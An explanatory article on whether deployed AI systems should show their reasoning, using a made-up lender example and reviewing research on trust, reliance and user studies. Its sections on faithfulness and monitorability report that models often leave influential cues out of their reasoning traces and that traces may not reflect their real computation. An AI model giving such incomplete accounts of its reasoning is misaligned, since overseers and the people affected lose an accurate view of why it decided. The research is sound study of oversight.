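# Showing the working of deployed AI systems: what it does for trust, what it costs, and whether the reasoning shown is real

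## What an AI system can show of its working

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to answer customers, sort claims or recommend decisions have to decide how much of a system's reasoning to show, and to whom. Many current systems are built on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text of their own. These systems can write out intermediate steps, list the documents behind an answer, or give reasons on request. All of this is commonly called "showing the working", a phrase from school mathematics, where pupils earn marks for the steps as well as the result. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil got the answer from the steps on the page. With a language model, that link needs evidence, and the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of working shown.

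To illustrate the differences, suppose a consumer lender uses an AI model to read each loan application and recommend whether a loan officer should approve it. One applicant asks for a loan that would cost her $230 a month. She earns $2,500 a month after tax and already repays $820 on other debts, so her repayments would come to $1,050, or 42 per cent of her income. The lender's limit is 40 per cent. The model recommends refusal, and the officer refuses.

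### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

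*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the sequence. The model writes the trace token by token until it produces a marker that ends the thinking. It then writes the answer, again token by token, with both the user's question and the trace as input. If q is the question, r the trace and a the answer, the probability of the whole output is

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r).

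The answer can therefore depend on the trace as well as the question, but the formula doesn't specify how much. A model might give nearly the same answer whatever the trace contained. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists this among the limits of written reasoning, noting that the text may be wrong or that later computation may not use it.

An example in *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, shows why the extra text helps. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the displayed steps, the model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21. It then finds that 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Once the model has written "147", that number is part of its input, and the model can use it in the next division.

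Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace this benefit to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. Each time a transformer produces a token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it at some point. This guarantees that some of the reasoning on a hard task appears in the trace, but Korbak and colleagues caution that other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network.

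*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, reports two findings that call for further caution. First, extra tokens give a model extra passes through its layers whatever the tokens mean, so a trace can help the model reach the right answer partly for reasons unrelated to its content. Researchers have studied this by replacing meaningful steps with filler such as dots. Second, models often run several lines of computation in parallel while writing a single line of text. A model may also need no written steps for a sum as easy as the invented applicant's 42 per cent.

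### Five things that pass for working

The table sets out what the invented lender could display for the refused application.

| What is on display | Who or what produces it | For the invented refusal | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, before its answer | "820 plus 230 is 1,050, so 42%. A debt of 70 ends in two months, then 39.2%. Policy counts current debts. Also three addresses in two years. Refuse." | Part of the computation that led to the answer |
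| Reasoning summary | Often another model, working from the trace | "Compared repayments with income, found them over the limit, recommended refusal." | What the trace contained, at second hand |
| Rationale | The model or a separate component, writing for a reader, often after the answer | "Repayments would take 42% of your income. Our limit is 40%." | Which reasons would support the decision |
| Action log | The software around the model | "10:02:11 opened application. 10:02:13 fetched credit file. 10:02:19 ran affordability calculator. 10:02:41 sent 'refuse' to officer." | What the system did, and when |
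| Cited sources or input factors | The model, or a separate method that scores inputs | "Repayments as a share of income (bank statements, credit file). Address history (credit file)." | Which inputs may have counted |

The trace has one advantage over the other written accounts as evidence. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and do not directly grade the trace, so there is less pressure on the trace to look good. It may therefore contain things that a polished answer would leave out, such as the debt that ends in two months. However, a deploying organisation cannot always get the trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes models that expose it, but the hosted services of OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary at most.

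A summary of the reasoning is further removed from the answer than the reasoning itself. According to Anthropic's guide, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The summary therefore played no part in producing the answer, and its value depends on what the summarising model kept. In the invented case, it omits the expiring debt, the one detail an officer might have wanted to raise with the applicant. Summaries can also contain more than a reader expects. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, prints a sample summary for a question about France's capital. The summary has several sentences about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence without that hint. Someone who has only the summary cannot tell whether the model's own trace considered any of this.

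Rationales raise a different problem because they are meant to satisfy a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) considers a component that learns from written explanations to produce similar text for a model's decisions. The component learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing guarantees that its text matches how the model decided. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models that explain themselves, and suggests that training on human ratings may discourage accurate explanations. A rationale is still useful to the applicant, who can check the 42 per cent against her own bank statements and learn which limit the lender applied.

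Software writes each entry in the action log as the event happens, so the log does not depend on the model's account of itself. If a trace includes a claim that the model checked the credit file, but the log has no request for that file, the claim is false. But the log cannot show whether anything in the file affected the model's decision. In OpenAI's own evaluations, reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring actions and outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought.

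Jacovi and Goldberg treat a list of influential inputs as a set of claims that someone can test. One test is erasure, which means removing the input that supposedly mattered most to see whether the decision changes, or removing the least important to see whether it stays the same. The invented lender could rerun the application without the address history. The result could mislead, though, because erasure assumes that inputs contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. If the high repayments and the three addresses were each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would change nothing, and both would wrongly look irrelevant.

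### Convincing, correct or faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning shown reflects what actually produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with how convincing readers find an explanation, or with whether the explanation is correct about the case. Jacovi and Goldberg call convincingness "plausibility" and argue that researchers do harm when they conflate it with faithfulness. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its principles for explainable AI, which separately require that an explanation be understandable to the individual user and that it correctly reflect the system's process.

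Suppose the invented lender's model refused because of the three addresses, and would have refused at 35 per cent too. The rationale about the 40 per cent limit is convincing, and it is correct because the figures are right and the policy does call for a refusal. But it is unfaithful because it doesn't give the model's actual reason, and the model will also refuse the next applicant with three addresses and modest debts, even though the policy does not support that refusal.

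Now suppose the rationale is convincing, but it cites a missed payment that is not in the credit file and played no part in the recommendation. For the opposite case, suppose a trace reads "three addresses in two years, unstable, refuse", but the credit bureau had entered one flat under three spellings. The officer finds the reason weak, and the tenancy agreement proves it wrong. Yet if that reason did drive the recommendation, the trace is the only accurate account of what happened and the most useful one to anyone trying to repair the system.

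A correct answer does not show that the steps leading to it were valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's final answer was right from whether its trace was a valid derivation of that answer. A trace can help the model reach a right answer without being valid, let alone faithful.

Testing whether readers make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't establish whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights did not show how the system reached its output. On this view, people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation,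 because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. A common one is the hint test, which plants a cue in the question and checks whether a model that follows the cue acknowledges it. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working mentions it. The invented lender could add a line to a file stating that a senior officer expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes to refusal and the trace doesn't mention the line, the trace has left out something that affected the recommendation. Models in Anthropic's own tests often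 made such omissions.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test, since any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, so that an organisation can judge whether it is faithful enough for a particular use. A related term, monitorability, means how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. Korbak and colleagues hold that an incomplete trace can still be valuable for this purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on AI fabrication often uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that an output sticks to the user's input. A letter that quotes the applicant's income accurately is faithful in that sense, regardless of what led to the refusal.

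### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or organisation under uncertainty. Reliance is acting on a system's output. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure user trust, similarly treats trust as an attitude that favours relying and reliance as the decision or action itself. A person can have one without the other. An officer at the invented lender may say in a staff survey that he distrusts the model and still accept nearly everything it recommends because the queue is long. The applicant may or may not trust the lender, but is never in a position to rely on the model's output.

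Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, rejecting advice that is correct, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Suppose the model is correct on 90 of 100 applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 90 right but catches none of the ten errors. A colleague who overrides eight of the errors and, by mistake, two of the good recommendations gets 96 right, even though she agrees with the model less often. Counting agreements alone would miss her better performance, yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers have used such counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

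Trust in a system is calibrated when it is higher where the system is more often right. If the invented model does well on salaried applicants and poorly on the self-employed, an officer with calibrated trust checks the self-employed files more carefully. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a stricter standard, under which the system's trustworthiness must also cause the trust. An officer who relies on the model for salaried applicants only because their files have tidier explanations would have the right level of trust by luck, and would trust the model too much on self-employed applicants if their explanations were tidy too.

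### Staff, customers and investigators

Three groups of people read what a system shows, for different reasons. Staff who act on its outputs need to decide, often within minutes, whether to accept a recommendation. Customers affected by a decision want to know why it was made, whether the facts behind it are right, and what they could change. Investigators and auditors come later, usually with many cases to review, and need to establish what the system did and what caused it. In a draft of the NIST principles, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues conclude that different users require different types of explanation.

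Each group would use the line about three addresses in the invented trace differently. The officer can check it against the tenancy agreement before he decides. The applicant can have the credit bureau correct it, if someone tells her it counted in the decision. An auditor would want to know how many other refusals had a similar line in their traces, which requires the stored traces and logs of thousands of applications. Those records would be useless to the officer and the applicant.

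Existing tools already reflect some of this division. OpenAI's gpt-oss guidance puts the raw trace and the summary in separate fields of the same response, so a developer can show the summary to end users and keep the trace for research. For investigators, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an AI agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look, and check their reading against the full transcript.

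The audiences also differ in how much faithfulness they need. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared an answer alone, an answer with a full trace and an answer with a summary. It treated the traces as parts of an interface whose effect on users is worth studying whether or not the traces match the model's computation. That approach is sensible for designing an officer's screen, but an auditor asking whether address history drove refusals has to establish whether the trace matches the computation. Staff sometimes need to know this too. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

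## The case for showing the working and the case against it

An organisation might show a system's working so that staff can catch its errors and learn where it tends to fail, or so that customers can contest its decisions. It might also hope that people will trust it more. Trust differs from the other aims because people can come to trust an organisation that doesn't deserve it.

### How trust forms

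*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces a person's trust in another party to three judgements: whether the party is skilled in the relevant area (ability), whether it has goodwill towards that person (benevolence), and whether it keeps to principles that person accepts (integrity). An applicant to the invented lender might think it competent but doubt that it cares what happens to her.

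In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted these ideas to machines, which have no goodwill or principles of their own. They argued that people judge a machine by its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the task) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence.

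Showing the working reveals more about a model's process than about its performance or purpose. If the officer reads that the model counted a debt with two months left to run, he learns something about its method, provided the trace is faithful. He learns much less about its performance, because a model with a poor record can still produce a well-argued recommendation. To judge performance, he needs the results of many past recommendations. The model's purpose is even harder to see. A trace about affordability limits would probably not reveal that the lender had tuned its model to favour the most profitable customers, although a stray line might.

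Showing the working can also reduce how much trust people need. An officer who has checked the 42 per cent against the applicant's bank statements no longer has to take the model's arithmetic on trust. A lender that judged disclosure only by asking officers how much they trusted the model would miss this benefit. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Their suggestions include showing a machine's past performance and intermediate results in a form operators can understand.

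### Errors, appeals and learning

Showing the working can help staff catch errors, but it can also lead them to overturn correct recommendations. Suppose the invented model gets ten recommendations in every 100 wrong, and in six of those ten the working contains some sign of the fault, such as a misread address. An officer who notices the fault in half of those six cases will correct three recommendations. However, he also reads the working behind the 90 correct recommendations, and some of it will look weak to him. If he overturns more than three of those 90, the lender makes more wrong decisions than it did before. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, though an unaffordable loan can do more harm than a mistaken refusal. The more accurate the model, the more the benefit of showing the working depends on officers leaving correct recommendations alone.

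Disclosure can help people contest decisions whether or not it makes them more trusting. The applicant can dispute her address history only if she knows it counted against her. If she learns only that the lender refused her, she won't know what evidence to send. For an appeal to work, the reason she receives must have affected the decision, or she may spend weeks correcting a record that made no difference. Someone at the lender must also have the authority and time to reverse the refusal.

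Staff may learn a system's limits by reading its working across many cases. A loan officer might notice, for example, that the model keeps treating a self-employed applicant's quiet month as a permanent fall in income. Such evidence is especially useful for refusals, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved, so they cannot show on their own where the model is too strict. The working can suggest where, but an officer who never sees any results may mistake fluent reasoning for good performance.

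### Visible effort

Another argument for disclosure, from research on services, is that customers value a service more when they can see work going into it. Researchers call showing customers this work "operational transparency."

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested the idea with mock travel and dating websites. In one experiment, 266 people searched online for the same flight. Some received results at once. Others waited 10 to 60 seconds with a progress bar, and in half of the waiting conditions they also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received identical results. People who watched the search rated the service's value at an average of 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar.

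The effect was large enough to change which service people preferred. Buell and Norton had 118 people in a laboratory try two sites, one instant and one slow. When the slow site displayed its search, 62 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 per cent after a minute, compared with 42 and 23 per cent when it displayed only a progress bar.

Learning how much the site was doing does not seem to explain why people valued it more when they watched it work. In an experiment by Buell and Norton with 143 people, some read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait, while others watched the search unfold. The readers believed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, and the watchers 28, yet the watchers valued the service more, at 5.13 against 4.49. Buell and Norton argue that visible effort makes customers grateful, and that grateful customers rate the service more highly.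 A further experiment with 116 people varied whether the search covered three sites or 36, and found no overall effect of the number. With 36 sites, however, watching the search raised perceived value from 4.47 to 5.16, while with three sites the gain was about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance.

The last experiment is the most relevant to a lender, which has to turn some applicants down. On a mock dating site, 280 people received a match with a "compatibility score" of 96.4 per cent and an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. Among those who got an attractive photograph, people who had watched a 15-second search rated the service at 4.06, against 3.34 for people who got their match instantly. With an unattractive photograph, visible effort made the result look worse, and those who had watched the search rated the service at 2.47, against 3.24 for the others. If loan applicants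 react in the same way, showing the model at work would please successful applicants but annoy rejected ones, who are the most likely to complain.

Visible effort may be a reason to show customers something while they wait, but it is not a reason to show them the real reasoning. Buell and Norton's sites were simulations, so participants gave credit for searches that never took place. A lender could presumably get the same benefit from an animation with no connection to its model.

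In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) studied a university dining hall where a wall separated the grill cooks from their customers. They linked the kitchen and the ordering point by silent video, using a tablet at each end. Over two weeks they varied who could see whom, surveyed 328 customers and timed 589 orders. Satisfaction with the food averaged 4.68 out of 7 when neither side could see the other. When both could, it rose 17.3 per cent to 5.49, and the cooks prepared orders 13.2 per cent faster. These figures come from the working paper; the 2017 journal version reports a 22.2 per cent increase in reported quality and a 19.2 per cent cut in preparation time.

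It would be natural to conclude that diners like to watch their food being made. The working paper's separate results point elsewhere:

| Who could see whom | Satisfaction with food (1–7) | Preparation time, as a share of standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Customers saw cooks | 4.87 | 95.0% |
| Cooks saw customers | 5.15 | 115.7% |
| Both | 5.49 | 86.8% |

When the customers could see the cooks but the cooks could not see them, neither customer satisfaction nor speed differed reliably from the baseline. When only the cooks could see, satisfaction rose even though the customers' view had not changed. Buell and colleagues conclude that the cooks had made better food. In their later laboratory experiment, employees who saw their customers felt more appreciated and intended to work harder.

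Much of the benefit therefore came from a change in the employees' work. The model, however, would make the same recommendation whether or not the applicant read its trace. The loan officer is more like the cooks. He might take more care over a refusal if he knew the applicant would read the reasons, but the grill station experiment can only suggest this.

### When more detail lowers trust

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied people who receive a disappointing result from an algorithm, a case closer to the refused loan. Students in an online course marked one another's essays, and software combined the marks and adjusted them for harsh, generous or inaccurate markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to one of three explanations. The first group read a single sentence describing the grade as the one their peers had given. The second also read that a statistical procedure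 had adjusted the marks for bias and accuracy. The third group read all of this and saw the individual marks and the adjustments.

The students had graded their own essays too, so Kizilcec could identify those who had expected to do better. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

| What the student saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
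| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

When students saw only their grade, disappointed students trusted the grading less than satisfied students did. The gap disappeared when students also read about the procedure, and it came back when they saw the marks as well. Across all students, the level of explanation had no detectable effect on trust, so an organisation that looked only at average trust would have concluded that the explanations did nothing.

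Kizilcec offers two possible reasons for the result. The extra figures may have confused people, since students who saw them rated their own understanding lower than those who had read only about the procedure. They may also have drawn attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the unwelcome grade. Applicants refused by the invented lender might likewise accept a plain account of the 40 per cent limit more readily than a full trace. But the evidence is thin. The study divided about a hundred students among six groups, and Kizilcec compared disappointed with satisfied students at each level of explanation but did not directly test one level against another. The trust score also averaged answers about understanding, fairness, accuracy and confidence in fellow students, so it measured more than trust in the software.

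Disclosure may change how people behave as well as what they think. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who learnt how an algorithm had scored them shifted their behaviour towards the score, even when the score was wrong. They warn that transparency measures used alone can have considerable side effects. For example, telling an applicant that a model rated her unreliable may harm her if she has no way to dispute the rating.

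### Overruling a system that seems easy to understand

Showing staff an AI system's working can lead them to trust their own judgement too much. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown's article for the MIT Sloan business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

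Employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with data on promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand. When the allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and made better decisions with it. According to Brown, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue when the two algorithms performed similarly.

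DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They call the main reason "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple rule made a surprising recommendation, allocators made up a story about how the sales figures had produced it, decided the rule had missed something, and overruled it. For instance, an allocator might blame rain for last week's poor sales and send more coats than the rule advised. Nobody could construct such a story for the opaque model's recommendations.

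However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of understanding. The opaque model used more data, and the allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The interviews suggested that this reassured them, but with only two algorithms to compare, nobody can tell how much acceptance would have fallen without those colleagues' involvement. Overruling an algorithm is also not always a mistake, since an allocator may know that a shop is about to close for repairs. It is also uncertain how far the finding extends to language models. An officer cannot recalculate a recommendation from a paragraph of prose the way an allocator can recalculate a weighted average by hand, so a readable trace might encourage the same overconfidence with less reason for it.

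Results from Zara, another fashion retailer, suggest that the kind of information matters. IESE Business School describes research on seven sales campaigns in which managers received price recommendations from software. Most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara then changed its dashboards to make the revenue managers had achieved easier to interpret. Adherence rose, most of all among the managers who had overridden the software most. The new dashboards gave managers clearer evidence about results, which Lee and See call performance, whereas the allocators at Tapestry had a clearer view of process.

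### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Some organisations may fear that people will trust them less if they mention AI at all, and *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) supports that fear. In 13 experiments, people trusted professors, analysts, managers, investment funds and others less when they disclosed their use of AI than when they did not disclose it. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to the work seeming less legitimate to observers, who felt it had not been done in the proper way. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded differently or was compulsory. But it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

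These experiments concern disclosing that AI was used, not how it reasoned. A lender whose customers already know about its model still has to decide whether to tell them how the model reached a recommendation. Schilke and Reimann did not test whether a good explanation would repair the loss of trust or deepen it.

Their participants mostly read short scenarios and said how much they would trust the person or company described. Buell and Norton also relied on paid participants, some online and some in a laboratory, who had no real flight or date at stake. The evidence from the dining hall, the online course, Tapestry and Zara is stronger in this respect because people dealt with real meals, grades and stock. But each of those results comes from one organisation, and the researchers tested video links, a grading procedure and software for stock and prices, not language models. Direct evidence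 about how people respond to a language model's written reasoning comes from a separate, newer group of experiments.

### Raising trust and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to treating more trust as a goal. In a 2013 talk, *What We Don't Understand About Trust*, she argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She had also questioned transparency, the usual remedy, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that transparency reduces secrecy, but deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and an organisation can publish a great deal while still misleading people.

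O'Neill's distinction changes how some of the experiments can be interpreted. Buell and Norton's participants rated a website more highly for a search it had only simulated. In Kizilcec's course, the shortest message described the grade as the one peers had given, although software had adjusted it. Students who saw the individual marks had a fuller and more accurate account, and some may have had good reason to object to what they saw. Their lower trust could have been a sign that the disclosure worked. Testing this would require knowing whether the adjustments were fair, which the trust scores do not measure. Similarly, if people trust an analyst only because they do not know she used AI, the missing disclosure protects her reputation without improving her work.

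The distinction also weakens one easy defence of disclosure. A lender with an unreliable model can publish pages of persuasive reasoning, and applicants who have no record of the model's results cannot tell it from a lender with a good one. O'Neill's own example of earning trust is a shop that takes back the socks she buys there without asking questions. She trusts it because this makes it vulnerable to her. The invented lender could similarly promise that a second officer will review any refusal within a week and that it will compensate applicants for its mistakes. That promise would be expensive to keep if its model often made mistakes.

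## What reading the reasoning does to people's judgement

Well before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers studied how explanations affect people. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations led people to agree with an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Explanations then were usually compact, such as a highlighted area of an image or a score for each input. A reasoning trace can run to pages of fluent prose, which gives readers more to check but may also impress them more. Since late 2025, several teams have run experiments on how people respond to reasoning traces.

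### Answers, summaries and full traces

Fernandes and colleagues recruited 570 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed results from 559. Each person worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI chat window beside the question. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and some saw the full reasoning trace before the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the model was right exactly half the time, so anyone who always copied it would score five.

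| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who read the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, yet they trusted the AI more and thought they had done just as well. People who read a summary also trusted the AI more, but they solved no more problems than the answer-only group. All three groups overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group did so by the most.

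Something other than the full trace may have lowered the scores, because that group's conditions differed in two other ways. OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used another of its models, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. The two models did equally well on the chosen problems, but one may write less clearly than the other. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the low score more striking. But it also let people continue without seeing the answer.

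The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. People who saw summaries trusted the AI modestly more but performed no better. The procedure still differed slightly, because they also rated the reasoning after every problem, and those extra questions could have affected how they felt about the AI.

Reading the reasoning did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones either. Participants rated their confidence after each problem on a 100-point scale, and were about six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Neither traces nor summaries widened that gap. In every group, participants' estimates of their total scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

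The participants' comments suggest why. About 35 per cent of the full-trace group described accepting the model's answers with little evaluation, and another 31 per cent let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 21 per cent worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning, compared with 29 per cent of the summary group. An organisation that shows reasoning so that staff can check it is relying on them to make this comparison, which most of these participants did not do.

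### When the reader knows something the model does not

Staff often have information that an AI system lacks. Suppose a loan applicant tells the loan officer that she starts a better-paid job next month. The officer should then give the model's recommendation less weight, however good its reasoning, because that reasoning is based on her current income.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created a similar situation with 752 online participants, who acted as hiring managers. Every candidate had scores for education, experience and "personality fit". A formula that gave the most weight to fit determined whom the company should hire. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI had only the education and experience scores. For the last 20, participants also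 had the fit score and were told that the AI did not.

For each candidate, participants made a decision on their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw brief reasoning with the recommendation, some saw longer reasoning, and some saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Chen and colleagues call the outcome trust, but they measured reliance, which is how often people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

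| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only people knew the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the fit score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once participants had the fit score, those in every group agreed with the AI less and made better decisions. But people who saw the reasoning followed the AI about four percentage points more often than people who did not, even though they knew the AI was missing the most important score.

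The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the agreement figures that reading the AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. When both sides had the same information, the AI was the better judge, so people who followed it more often did slightly better. This higher starting point left their accuracy less room to rise, which may explain some of their smaller gain. The agreement figures do not depend on the starting point, since the groups differ even on the second 20 candidates alone.

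### Recognising a wrong answer

Palod and colleagues asked 125 high school graduates to judge whether answers they mostly could not work out themselves were correct. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

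Palod and colleagues divided participants into five groups of 25. Four groups saw something alongside the answer: the model's full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so a person who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40 per cent.

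| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a full reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. People who read a one-sided argument accepted more of both. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments both make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to their limited knowledge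 of the subjects.

The paper also describes the two-sided argument as the only display that helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller margins. None of these differences is secure. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gap between 53.8 and 60.4 per cent amounts to about 13 judgements, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text gives no significance tests.

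After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, which had played no part in producing the answers, but for 56.5 per cent of the traces. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

The same ratings suggest that readers' confusion can be useful. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A muddled trace may therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong. If so, tidying the text before staff see it would remove a warning.

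### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which kinds of error readers notice. They showed 800 online participants one AI explanation each, which gave a moral judgement about a picture and a short description of what was happening. In some explanations, the researchers left out a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system with similar ones.

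| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People trusted the system less when they noticed an error in its reasoning. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust score of 1.99, while those who missed the error gave it 3.12, close to the score for sound reasoning.

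Missing steps are harder to spot because every sentence on the page may be true. The invented lender's summary, for example, leaves out the debt that ends in two months. An officer could reread it and find nothing wrong unless he also opened the credit file. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning from six AI models. When the same models checked reasoning, they had more trouble with missing steps than with contradictions or inventions. A second model therefore can't reliably replace a reader who knows the case.

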